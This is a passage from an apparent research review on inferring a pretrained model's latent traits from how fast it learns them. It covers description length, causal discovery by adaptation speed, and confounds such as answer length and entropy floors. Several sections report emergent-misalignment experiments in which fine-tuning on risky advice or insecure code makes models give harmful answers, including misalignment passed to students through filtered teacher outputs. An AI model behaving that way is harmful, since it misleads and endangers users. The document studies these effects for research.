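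Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, applied the same idea to probes, the small classifiers that read information from a model's activations. They trained probes to predict either each word's real part of speech or a randomly assigned tag. On the lowest layer of the model ELMo, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), but the description length was also greater, at 302 kilobits compared with 173. Voita and Titov interpret description length as including the "amount of effort" needed to reach a given accuracy. The probe could memorize the random tags, but it needed much more data to do so.

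Total description length also includes whatever remains unpredictable at the end of training. Voita and Titov estimate the effort alone by subtracting the final network's cost of encoding the same data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, instead subtract its average loss on new data:

excess description length = Σ_i [loss on example i before training on it − final loss on new data]

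Random labels have a large description length but an excess description length near zero, because a network learns nothing from them that helps with new examples. In the worked example, the final loss is the same for both rules and accounts for only 0.2 bits of each total, so subtracting it makes little difference. It could matter a lot when comparing two traits whose data are not equally predictable.

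Donoway and colleagues developed the measure to distinguish fine-tuning that elicits a latent ability from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. They argue that neither the number of examples nor description length alone cleanly distinguishes the two, partly because a latent ability and a missing one can look the same before training.

It was uncertain whether these extra bits measure what training has written into the weights, because the sender encodes only labels. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved that for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the description length minus the final network's loss on those labels is, on average, at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. This supports using the extra bits as an upper limit on how much a network has had to learn. But the result gives only an upper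 limit for each behavior, so comparing two behaviors runs into the same problem as with Kolmogorov complexity.

### Ease of extraction and amount of evidence

Description length can also help predict how much inoculation a model will need. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that a model's use of a feature depends on extractability, which is how easily the model can learn to detect the feature, and evidence, which is how often the training data show that the rival feature is unreliable. They measured extractability by description length.

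Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the reliable feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious one was whether the sentence began with certain words, such as "often". Each initial training set had 2,000 sentences, all with either both features or neither. The researchers then added varying shares of ungrammatical sentences that had only the spurious feature, and recorded the smallest share at which the model classified almost perfectly.

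The easier the reliable feature was to extract relative to the spurious one, the less evidence the models needed. The rank correlation between relative extractability and required evidence was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, and it was similar whether description lengths were compared by ratio or by difference. In most cases, relative extractability predicted the required evidence better than either feature's extractability alone. When the reliable feature was easier to extract, the models sometimes relied on it without any evidence against the spurious one.

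Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found a similar relationship in reinforcement learning. They rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively if the prompt had a target feature, and for continuing it negatively if it didn't. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious one was the word "review" before the rating. In three of the tasks, as the target feature became harder to extract, the share of training prompts that GPT-2 needed to have only the spurious feature rose from 1% to 5% to 50%.

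Those shares were enough for GPT-2 to stop being misled by the spurious feature. On prompts that had only the target feature, more evidence helped in the task with ratings, but in most of the other tasks GPT-2 did not learn that the target feature was sufficient. Reinforcement learning, like the training of Jha and colleagues' small networks, could weaken a model's reliance on the spurious feature without fully teaching it to rely on the target feature.

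A trait can also seem quick to learn because it appears alongside a highly extractable cue, one the model can easily detect. Suppose all the long-winded training answers follow prompts that begin with "Explain". A model could learn to write at length only after that word, which may take very few examples because the word is easy to detect. An experimenter who tested the model only on prompts of the same kind would wrongly conclude that long-windedness in general was easy to instill.

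The evidence from Lovering and colleagues is correlational, and they say they have not established whether extractability causes a model to use a feature. Testing that would require changing how hard a feature is to learn while keeping the rest of the task the same.

### Predicting when a network will change rules

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, made changes of this kind in an artificial task. They start from a theory in which a network chooses the rule that gives the shortest total description of N training examples:

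total cost = cost of the rule + N × loss per example

The cost of the rule is fixed, while the loss adds up with every example. A simple but unreliable rule is therefore cheaper for small datasets, and a complex but accurate one is cheaper for large datasets. The two totals are equal when

N = (cost of complex rule − cost of simple rule) / (loss of simple rule − loss of complex rule)

For example, a rule that is right 75% of the time has a loss of at least 0.81 bits per example. If a rule that is always right takes 800 more bits to describe, the network should switch to it after just under 1,000 examples.

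Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. The network had to classify whether each digit was at least 5, and could rely on the digit's shape or its color. Color was easier to learn but less reliable. In a second set-up, shape was the simpler cue, and the more accurate alternative required memorizing a collection of watermarks. The researchers estimated each rule's complexity by training networks on data in which only the relevant feature was informative and measuring the extra description length. They then trained new networks on the complete task with different amounts of data, and identified the feature each one relied on by shuffling the features and measuring how much accuracy fell.

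The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Networks switched to shape earlier when color was less reliable, and switched away from shape later when there were more watermarks to memorize. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation across existing features, because the researchers controlled reliability and complexity directly. They also show that how quickly networks learn two rules separately can predict which one they use when both are available.

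The theory described the switch itself less accurately. It predicts a sudden jump from one rule to the other, but the networks changed gradually and probably used both features for a while. Marty and colleagues considered only rules based on separate features, whereas real tasks often have many overlapping, partly reliable cues. Their networks were also small and started from random weights. They suggest that pretraining reduces the penalty on complex rules, so that a model adopts them with less data. This would explain why RoBERTa models with more pretraining needed less inoculation, but they did not test it.

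Counting examples can also be misleading when training time is limited. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained Transformers and simpler networks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) to tell whether the number of 1s in a hidden subset of bits was odd or even. With 18-bit strings and at most 10,000 training steps, a Transformer trained on 8,000 different examples reached 75.7% accuracy on new strings, while one trained on 80,000 stayed at chance because it hadn't had time to fit them. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the Transformer with 80,000 examples reached 100%. MLPs improved with more data even when the number of steps was fixed. The number of examples a behavior needs therefore depends on the architecture and the number of training steps.

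### From a common start to a return trip

All of these comparisons between rules use a common-start design, and description length and inoculation are good measures of what a network favors at the start. They support using asymmetric learnability in that design, provided the data for A and B are comparable.

These results are much weaker evidence about the crossed design, because Warstadt and colleagues mixed the inoculating examples into the ambiguous data from the beginning of fine-tuning. The model saw evidence against the surface rule before it could settle on that rule, so the experiment didn't test how hard it is to dislodge a rule the model has already learned. That might take more than the ten examples that were enough to prevent the model from learning it.

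Description length could easily be extended to a crossed design, but under a matched criterion the original network's head start would cancel out, as it does in the toy model. If each copy in the worked example first learned to give its own rule a probability of 0.875, the first block would take 12 bits to encode in both directions. Any remaining difference would come from speed of learning. One copy might learn faster because of something both copies inherited from the original network, or because one rule is easier to learn.

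By symmetry of information, both designs would give the same difference for an ideal learner. Checking this in a real network would require measuring both differences with the same data and the same blocks. None of these studies did so, because none took a network that had adopted one rule and retrained it to follow the other.

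## What happened when speed of adaptation was used to tell cause from effect?

Researchers have already used relative learning speed to infer a hidden property in causal discovery, which tries to work out from data which variables cause which. Their method is easier to check than a claim about a language model's traits, because anyone who simulates the data knows the right answer. The method worked in the first experiments. A later analysis, by a team that included one of the original researchers, found that speed depends on how far a model's parameters have to move, and that the wrong causal model's parameters sometimes have less far to move.

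### Two models of the same data

Rain leads people to carry umbrellas, and umbrellas do not cause rain. But a record of whether it rained each day and whether a certain passer-by had an umbrella can be described in either order. With X for rain and Y for the umbrella,

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y)

A causal model stores the probability of rain and the probability of an umbrella in each kind of weather. A reversed model stores the probability of an umbrella and the probability of rain with and without one. Both can fit the same observations equally well, so comparing their fit doesn't show whether rain causes umbrellas or umbrellas cause rain.

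*A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) proposed changing the distribution and seeing which model adapts faster. If the climate becomes wetter, the probability of rain, P(X), changes, but people respond to rain as they did before. The causal model therefore has to update only P(X), while the reversed model has to update both of its parts.

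They supported this by counting parameters. If each variable has N possible values, the causal model has to re-estimate N − 1 free parameters and the reversed model N² − 1, which is 9 against 99 when N is 10. They expected the number of examples needed to grow roughly in line with the parameter count.

To test the idea, the researchers simulated pairs of variables with ten values each. They drew 100 training distributions and changed the distribution of the cause in 100 ways for each, for 10,000 runs in total. The causal model typically adapted faster. Most of the difference appeared in the first 10 to 20 examples, and the two models eventually reached the same likelihood, so comparing them after full training would have found no difference.

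For this reason, Bengio and colleagues scored each model by its total loss over a short run of new examples, which amounts to a description length with blocks of one example. They then trained a single number representing the probability that X causes Y. It started at 50% and approached 100% within 500 of these short runs.

All of these runs changed the cause. The team chose this case to make the advantage easier to see, and noted that it would be smaller if P(Y | X) changed instead.

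### Speed as distance

Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, doubted the argument from parameter counts, because the standard guarantees for stochastic gradient descent typically do not depend on how many parameters need updating. They started from one of those guarantees instead. After T steps, each on a fresh example,

expected remaining error ≤ (δ/a + aB²) / (2√T), where δ = ‖θ₀ − θ*‖²

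The error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution still is from the new one. The constant a sets the learning rate, and B is a limit on the size of the gradients, which is the same for both models. The models differ mainly in δ, the squared distance from the starting parameters θ₀ to the nearest parameters θ* that fit the new distribution. Two models can therefore start with the same loss but adapt at different speeds, because one starts farther from its θ*.

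An upper limit on each model's error cannot prove which one adapts faster. But in the team's simulations, models that started farther from the target tended to have more error left after 100 steps.

They then calculated δ for variables with K possible values. The parameters are scores, which are logarithms of probabilities up to a constant. Their Proposition 1 covers changes to the cause:

δ_reversed ≥ K · δ_causal

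The factor of K follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and the passer-by carries an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. If the chance of rain rises to 50%, the odds of rain go from 1:4 to 1:1, a factor of four. The odds of rain rise by the same factor whether or not the passer-by has an umbrella. The reversed model therefore has to make the same adjustment twice, once for each value of Y, and also update the overall frequency of umbrellas. If Y had K values, it would have to make the adjustment K times.

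Their Proposition 2 covers changes to the effect, in which Y is drawn from a new distribution regardless of X. An example would be a passer-by who starts deciding at random whether to carry an umbrella. In this case,

δ_causal − δ_reversed = (K − 1)(‖s* − c‖² − R²)

where s* stands for the scores of Y's new distribution, and c and R depend only on the original data. If s* falls inside a ball with center c and radius R, the causal model is nearer to its target. If s* falls outside the ball, the reversed model is nearer. The table applies both propositions to the umbrella example.

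| Change | δ, causal model | δ, reversed model |
|---|---|---|
| Rain on 50% of days instead of 20% | 0.96 | 2.47 |
| Umbrella on a random 50% of days | 4.83 | 5.37 |
| Umbrella on a random 5% of days | 13.50 | 6.63 |

With these numbers, the causal model is nearer only if the random share of days with an umbrella is between about 39% and 93%. At 5%, the causal model has to make umbrellas rare separately for rainy days and for dry days, while the reversed model lowers their overall frequency once. The reversed model also has to unlearn the link between umbrellas and rain, but the size of that change is 4.83 whatever the new share is.

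If X and Y were unrelated to begin with, R is zero and the causal model can never be nearer after a change to the effect.

### The simulations

To see how often this matters, Le Priol and colleagues simulated variables with K = 20 values. They drew 100 reference distributions from each of two priors. Under the dense prior, all possible lists of probabilities were equally likely. Under the sparse prior, each value of the cause tended to lead to only a few values of the effect. For every reference distribution, they tried one random change to the cause and one to the effect, and tuned each model's learning rate so that the model did as well as possible after 100 examples.

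| Prior | Faster after a change to the cause | Faster after a change to the effect | Faster on average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Causal model, clearly | Reversed model | Causal model |
| Sparse | Causal model, slightly | Neither | Neither |

Under the dense prior, the ball is small and most changes to the effect fall outside it, which is why the reversed model adapted faster after such changes. The causal model still adapted faster on average because its lead after changes to the cause was larger. Under the sparse prior, changes to the effect produced errors about ten times as large as changes to the cause did, and these larger errors hid the small signal in the average.

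The dense prior also reveals the causal direction before any adaptation. The effect's distribution is an average over all the values of the cause, so it tends to be more even than the cause's. With ten values per variable, guessing that the more evenly distributed variable is the effect is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. Bengio and colleagues drew their distributions from the dense prior. The sparse prior treats the two variables alike, and the causal model's advantage was much smaller under it. The priors differ in other ways too, so this does not show how much of the original advantage came from the dense prior revealing the direction.

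Le Priol and colleagues also found a case in which counting parameters fails even though very little changes. They altered the effect's distribution for a single value of the cause, so the causal model had to update K parameters and the reversed model K² + K. The two distances are on a similar scale, and the causal model had no significant advantage in the simulations, although the parameter count suggests one of about K to 1.

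Distance also depends on the choice of parameters used to describe the model. For normally distributed variables, the team compared two sets of parameters that describe the same distributions with the same causal direction. With one set, a change to the cause always left the reversed model at least as far from its target as the causal model was from its own. With the other, the causal model tended to be nearer, but not always.

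Adaptation speed therefore mainly measured distance to the target under a particular parameterization. It reliably indicated the causal direction when the cause changed, but someone who doesn't know the direction usually doesn't know which variable changed either.

### Distance in a crossed design

The bound applies fairly naturally to an experiment that trains different traits from the same starting weights. If a model learns to be terse faster than it learns to be long-winded, its weights may have started closer to a terse solution. Two models that answer every prompt identically could still differ in this distance, because it depends on their weights. Full fine-tuning and LoRA also parameterize a change differently, so they could give different asymmetries for the same pair of traits.

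A crossed design is harder to interpret. If each run ended exactly where the other began, δ would be the same in both directions, because distance is symmetric, and the bound would give no reason to expect an asymmetry. The distances can differ only because many settings of the weights produce each behavior, and each run can move toward the nearest one. If terse solutions were spread widely through weight space and long-winded ones were rare, a long-winded copy would usually be close to a terse solution, while a terse copy might be far from any long-winded one.

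That asymmetry would be worth knowing about, but it might reflect the architecture more than anything the model learned in pretraining. The bound also assumes a convex loss, which has no separate valleys where training can get stuck. Language models don't have convex losses, and distances between fine-tuned models are hard to interpret for other reasons too.

### Later replies and repairs

Later work mostly confirmed the pattern. In *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2023) added a third variable, such as race or gender, that influences both the cause and the effect. Changing the cause still favored the causal model by a factor of at least K. Changing the effect could favor either model, and changing only the third variable favored neither.

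With more variables, the direction of the arrows in a causal graph may matter less than having few of them. In *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022) simulated systems of 10 or 20 variables. Some models predicted each variable from all the others, and some only from its direct neighbors in the graph. The second group adapted considerably faster. In that group, the model that used only true causes was only slightly faster than the rest, including one with every arrow reversed. Most of the speed therefore came from a property shared by the correct and reversed models.

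One repair is to work out which variable changed. Le Priol and colleagues suggest a method for this from *Learning Neural Causal Models from Unknown Interventions* (Ke, Bilaniuk and colleagues, 2019). After a change, the method finds the variable that the old model now predicts worst and assumes that this is the one that changed. It then ranks the candidate causal graphs by how well they predict the other variables, so a large error on the changed variable can't dominate the comparison as it did under the sparse prior.

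In *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) count how many parts of each model have changed instead of measuring speed. They prove that if X causes Y and either P(X) or P(Y | X) changes, then both P(Y) and P(X | Y) change. So if only one part of the causal model changes, the count is one for the causal model and two for the reversed model, however far the parameters have to move. Counting this way identifies the right model for all three changes in the umbrella table, including the one for which distance favors the wrong model.

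The proof excludes exact coincidences. In the umbrella example, the passer-by originally has an umbrella on 26% of days. If the random share were also 26%, P(Y) would stay the same and the count would be one for each model. The method also requires that changes affect only some parts of the system, which Perry and colleagues call "a *hypothesis* regarding causal systems, not a fact".

Bornschein, Chiappa and colleagues (2021), in *Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks*, also favor fast learning, but they justify this by the number of examples a model needs rather than the number of gradient steps. They score a causal graph by its description length. In one simulation, a model that used an unnecessary variable as well as the useful one predicted clearly worse after 100 examples than a model that used only the useful one, but about equally well after 1,000. Description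 length preserves that early difference. This method also works on data from a single unchanging distribution, although several graphs often score almost equally on such data.

The newest version of the idea, Tamim's (2026) *Causal Direction from Convergence Time*, returns to counting steps. It trains one network to predict Y from X and another to predict X from Y on the same data, and infers that the one that reaches a fixed loss first is predicting effect from cause. In one set of simulations, Y was the cube of X plus noise. The method was right in 26 of 30 runs when both variables had been rescaled to the same variance, but in only 6 of 30 without rescaling, so its accuracy depended heavily on the units of the variables.

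Even with rescaling, the number of steps does not measure speed alone. Tamim argues partly that the reversed network has a higher entropy floor, because noise makes it harder to recover X from Y than to predict Y from X. In one run, the forward network reached the threshold in 161 steps, while the reversed network had not reached it after 3,000. If the threshold is below a network's floor, the network will never reach it, however quickly it learns.

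## Could one behavior be harder to learn only because its data are harder?

It could. An entropy floor can keep a network from ever reaching Tamim's threshold, and it causes the same problem when two runs teach a language model different traits, A and B. The examples of A and B are never identical, and anything that makes one dataset easier to learn can look like a difference in how deeply the traits are embedded.

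### Loss that no training can remove

Suppose half the answers in a dataset open with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", at random. No model can bring its average loss on that first word below 0.69, however long it trains. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule, which is exact:

L = H(Y | X) + E_X[ KL( P(Y | X) ‖ Q(Y | X) ) ]

P is the distribution of answers in the data, and Q is the model's. The first term is the entropy floor, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the prompt and P. The second is the excess loss, which is zero when the model's distribution matches P. Here is an invented example, in nats per token:

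| | Terse answers | Long-winded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy floor | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Excess loss | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Raw loss | 0.16 | 0.21 |

The raw loss is 31% higher for the long-winded answers, although the model has learned both datasets equally well. Stopping at a fixed raw loss makes the comparison worse. If training ends when the loss reaches 0.18, the terse run stops with an excess of 0.03, and the long-winded run never stops because its loss never falls that low. Equal raw losses can also mislead, since at 0.21 on both datasets the terse run would have six times as much left to learn.

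Ji and colleagues' comparison of forward and inverse alignment has this weakness. Their two losses for Llama 2 on general instructions differ by 0.043, which is less than the gap between the two floors in the table. If the earlier copy's answers were more predictable, that alone could have produced the result.

Subtracting the floor requires knowing it, but *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that you can't tell how much of a model's loss is floor from the text or from the loss itself. Researchers usually fit or assume a value. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates a floor of 0.317 nats per byte for a collection of recent text, on which the best model had a loss of 0.334. Lowering that estimate by about 5% would double the model's excess loss.

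The floor is easier to estimate in fine-tuning experiments if a language model wrote the training answers. If those answers are ordinary samples from the model's distribution, the average negative log-probability it gave them estimates the floor. In Ji and colleagues' design, saved copies of the model wrote all the answers, so this correction would be easy to make.

The floor also depends on how the experimenter presents the data. A prompt that ends "answer yes or no" leaves less to guess than one that doesn't, so a behavior with more specific prompts will appear better learned. The choice of tokens also affects the floor. *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (2024) studies merging near-duplicate tokens. The merged text is easier to predict, so comparing its loss directly with that of the unmerged text is unfair.

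Equal excess loss per token still wouldn't prove that two traits are equally strong, because an excess of 0.01 adds up to 0.2 over a 20-token answer and 4 over a 400-token one. Much of the excess may also come from vocabulary or facts unrelated to the trait.

### A recovery that depended on length

Rao and colleagues' experiment with financial advice shows how easily a difference in data can be mistaken for a property of the model. They started with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. They took risky answers from an existing dataset and had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each of the same questions. They then trained the model in three phases, either risky–safe–risky or safe–risky–safe. They ran one version with a single rank-1 adapter and another with rank-32 adapters throughout the model.

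During training, the model repeatedly answered eight harmless questions, 50 times each. GPT-4o mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as emergently misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

In the bad–good–bad order, the model recovered rapidly after 40 safe examples and then resisted the second round of risky answers. But starting with safe answers, in the good–bad–good order, did not prevent misalignment in the second phase.

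The safe answers had been longer than the risky ones, and neither effect held up well once Rao and colleagues roughly matched their token counts. They saw similar trends with medical advice, but do not report how many examples recovery took after the matching, so it can't be compared with the original 40.

They also did not establish why length mattered. The 40 long safe answers may have supplied as much training as a much larger number of short ones, which would help explain the quick recovery. This explains the later resistance less easily, because the last phase used the same risky answers that had misaligned the model the first time.

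The gradients seemed to support the idea that safety came naturally to the model. In the bad–good–bad run with rank-32 adapters, the gradient norm, which measures how strongly a batch pushes on the weights, was lower in the safe phase than in either risky phase. Rao and colleagues suggested that the model might be resisting misalignment and finding it easier to return to safe behavior. However, they report gradient norms only for the original answers, before the lengths were matched.

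Length alone could account for the lower norms. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, compared answers of different lengths in an ordinary instruction dataset. Answers of 4 to 9 tokens had average losses between 2 and 12, while those of 173 to 321 tokens mostly fell between 1 and 4. The first token of an answer is hard to predict, and so is an early ending. In a short answer, these high losses are averaged over fewer tokens. Higher losses tend to produce larger gradients, and *LESS* (2024) reports smaller gradient norms for longer answers.

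A large gradient also doesn't necessarily mean a large change in the behavior of interest. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 answers averaging 3 tokens, it complied with 1.82% of harmful requests, the lowest rate among their five length groups.

These results come from one base model, a few datasets, and a test with only eight questions. A standard benchmark of harmful requests showed no strong sign of misalignment, so the findings concern harmful answers to harmless questions. Matching the lengths left other differences, such as style.

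Easy realignment does occur elsewhere. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built 12 datasets, each covering one kind of request in one domain, such as medical advice or summaries of financial texts. Every prompt had an aligned and a misaligned answer. Across three model families, training on aligned data from almost any of the datasets brought misalignment close to zero. But each dataset had 4,100 training examples, so this doesn't show that recovery takes only a few. The aligned and misaligned answers may also differ in length, even though they share prompts.

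The direction of the length bias depends on the unit of measurement. Counting examples favors long-winded behavior, and so does raw loss per token, because short answers have higher losses. Counting tokens favors terse behavior, because long answers use more tokens. When lengths vary within a dataset, the averaging rule also matters. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that averaging over all the tokens in a batch gives long answers more weight, while averaging within each answer first weights all answers equally.

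### Other differences between the two datasets

The format of training data can matter as much as its content. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Changing the format lowered the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. The advice format produced more misalignment than the code format, and it more closely resembled the test questions. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the trained models also gave less harmful answers to test prompts that lay farther from the training data in the original model's activations (average rank correlation −0.73). A behavior will therefore look easier to learn if its training prompts resemble the test prompts.

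Variety has a similar effect. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, fine-tuned two language models on different selections from three sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the questions into clusters and measured how far each selection departed from the full dataset's mix of clusters. Selections that departed further gave lower accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. The behavior with more varied examples will therefore score better on a broad test, though the one with repetitive examples may score better on a narrow test because repetitive examples are easy to fit.

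Mislabeled examples make a behavior look harder to learn. If one in ten answers labeled terse is long, a model that fits the data perfectly will be terse only 90% of the time and will never meet a 95% criterion, however many examples it trains on. Uncertainty about whether the next answer will be terse or long also adds about 0.33 nats per answer to the entropy floor.

A complicated behavior usually takes longer to learn than a simple one. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) controlled complexity by generating math problems with a chosen number of arithmetic operations. More examples helped at every level of difficulty, but in other experiments, with ordinary math data, the gains from easy examples leveled off sooner. A model trained only on easy problems could get better at those and worse at hard ones. So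 the simpler behavior has an advantage, especially when the test is as easy as the training data.

Complexity also depends on the model's earlier training, though. When the model first practiced on problems with up to eight operations instead of six, the examples that helped it most were harder. Asymmetric learnability is supposed to reveal this kind of history, so removing every difference in difficulty could also remove the effect under study.

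Easy tasks can also obscure the effect of pretraining. Askin and colleagues pretrained small models on artificial tasks that each had two acceptable answers, such as the first or the last item in a sequence. They trained the models to give one answer everywhere, retrained them to give the other in a single domain, and measured how far the change spread. On the easiest task, the spread was between 15% and 18% whether the second answer had made up 32.5% or 100% of the pretraining data. On the hardest, it rose from about 7% to 15%. Spread is different from learning speed, but an experimenter who used only the easiest task would have missed most of the effect of pretraining.

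Who wrote the training answers affects how easily a model learns from them, because some writing is more predictable to it. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, collected several answers to each instruction and kept the one to which the model already gave the highest probability. Loss stayed lower throughout training than with randomly chosen answers. The resulting models also outscored models trained on answers from a much larger model, by up to 13.8 percentage points on average across benchmarks. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) similarly finds that a model's own answers are more predictable to it than reference answers, and suggests that training on them changes the weights less. If an experimenter has the model write the terse examples but hires people to write the long-winded ones, terseness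 will probably look easier to learn.

Finally, some examples show a trait more clearly than others. In the toy model, doubling the evidence in each example of A created an asymmetry without any prior. Something similar seems to happen with real data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compiles 49 fine-tuning datasets, some in both overt and subtle versions. It uses the most overt version because that version is most likely to cause broad misalignment. An experiment that compared overtly harmful answers with only slightly careful ones would make harm look easier to learn.

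Filtering can create this mismatch by accident. In another of their experiments, Askin and colleagues removed misaligned answers from the misaligned teacher models' data but left the aligned teachers' data unfiltered. The misaligned teachers passed some of their misalignment to students through the harmless-looking answers that remained, while the aligned teachers restored misaligned students almost completely, so the return to alignment looked easier. Among Llama models, the misaligned teachers averaged 83.3% misaligned answers, and students fine-tuned on their filtered answers averaged 57.6%.

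Filtering can't explain the whole asymmetry. In a variant where the students wrote the answers and the teachers only scored them, students reached 67.2% without a filter, well short of their teachers. Adding a filter made little difference. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' original safety training may be responsible, which would be a real effect of their history.

A shift in behavior may also have little to do with the trait the data were meant to teach. *Position* (2026), a critique of misalignment research, fine-tuned models on harmless but unusual preferences. After training on odd aesthetic tastes, 5.88% of coherent answers (54 of 918) counted as misaligned. Another team had found 4.01% after training on deliberately insecure code. Some of what looks like learning to be bad could therefore be a reaction to unusual data. A control dataset helps only if it matches the training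 data in other respects, but the insecure-code dataset and its usual secure-code control share fewer than 5% of their prompts.

### Measuring difficulty for a particular model

With so many possible mismatches, it would help to have a single measure of how hard each dataset is. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measure how much a family of models, V, can use the input to predict the output. An encrypted film review contains as much information about the reviewer's opinion as the original, but a model that can't decrypt it can use none of that information. The definition is

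I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss the family can reach without seeing the input, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can reach when it sees the input. The more usable information a dataset has, the easier the dataset is for that family.

To estimate this, an experimenter fine-tunes one copy of a model on the normal data and another on the same outputs with every input left blank. For a single held-out example, the pointwise version is

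PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

where g′ is the copy that sees the input and g is the one that doesn't. If they give the correct label probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the PVI is 2 bits. Averaging over examples gives the usable information in the whole dataset.

Ethayarajh and colleagues applied this measure to two datasets that ask whether one sentence follows from another, and to a third that asks whether a sentence is grammatical. One of the two datasets with the same task was clearly easier for the model BERT than the other. In all three datasets, BERT's predictions began to go wrong at a PVI of about 0.5 bits, so PVI values seemed comparable across datasets. Some of the sentences with the lowest PVI were mislabeled, so the measure is also useful for finding labeling errors.

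Usable information is a poor measure of how hard a trait like terseness is to learn. If every answer in a dataset is terse, the copy given no prompts also learns to be terse. Terseness then makes the answers more probable under both copies, so most of its effect disappears in the subtraction. The difference mainly reflects how well the prompt predicts the content of the answer. Usable information is therefore a reasonable check on whether the terse and long-winded datasets have equally difficult content, as long as the check allows for length, because the bits add up over an answer.

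Usable information also can't distinguish a dataset that is simple for any model from one that is easy for this model because it has already learned much of what it needs. Scores from different models had correlations above 0.80 on one of the sentence-pair datasets, but only 0.40 to 0.65 on the grammar dataset. The complexity of a behavior given a pretrained model is ambiguous in the same way.

Recent results with larger language models give little reason to rely on any one score. Pandia and colleagues adapted PVI and four other difficulty measures for fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Training on the examples ranked hardest by these measures often worked no better than training on a random selection. The study tested ways to choose training data, not whether the scores measure difficulty correctly, but it suggests that two datasets with the same difficulty score could differ considerably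 in how well a model learns from them.

*Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds no universally accepted rigorous definition of data difficulty. Researchers use substitutes such as loss, perplexity (how surprising a text is to a model) and the number of training steps needed to learn an example. The last would be circular here, because dividing the steps needed to learn each behavior by a difficulty score made from those same steps would erase any asymmetry, whatever its cause.

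Usable information may work better as a test for one suspected mismatch at a time. *Data Checklist* (2024) uses it to test datasets, and includes a conditional form that measures how much an input adds once another feature is known. An experimenter could give a model only the length of each answer and measure how well it predicts whether the answer is safe. On Rao and colleagues' original data, this test would probably have revealed the problem before any of the training cycles began.

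## How do the loss, the optimizer and the stopping point distort the comparison?

Matching the datasets for A and B on length, format and difficulty isn't enough to make the comparison fair, because the training procedure also affects how fast a model learns. The loss, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and the stopping point can each create an asymmetry or hide one. Models with a single adjustable number are enough to show how.

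### Where training stops

Let z be the log-odds of the new behavior, so that its probability is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training on examples of the behavior minimizes −log σ(z). With very small steps, gradient descent follows a smooth path called gradient flow:

dz/dt = 1 / (1 + e^z)

Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.1, five units of time are 50 steps. Rearranging gives dt = (1 + e^z) dz. Integrating from a start z₀ to a stopping point z₁ gives

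t = (z₁ − z₀) + (e^(z₁) − e^(z₀))

The first bracket is the distance in log-odds. The second is small while the behavior is rare and very large once the behavior is nearly certain, because the loss is then almost flat.

| Starting log-odds | Time to 50% | Time to 90% | Time to 99% | Time to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 (0.03%) | 9.0 | 19.2 | 111.6 | 1,013.9 |
| −4 (1.8%) | 5.0 | 15.2 | 107.6 | 1,009.9 |
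| 0 (50%) | 0 | 10.2 | 102.6 | 1,004.9 |

The time to reach even odds closely tracks the prior. A model that starts 4 units of log-odds further back needs 4 more units of time. The first two rows differ by the same 4 units at every threshold, but at 99% that is less than 4% of the total time, and ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide it. A strict threshold mostly measures how long the model takes to go from fairly sure to very sure, which is the same for every starting point.

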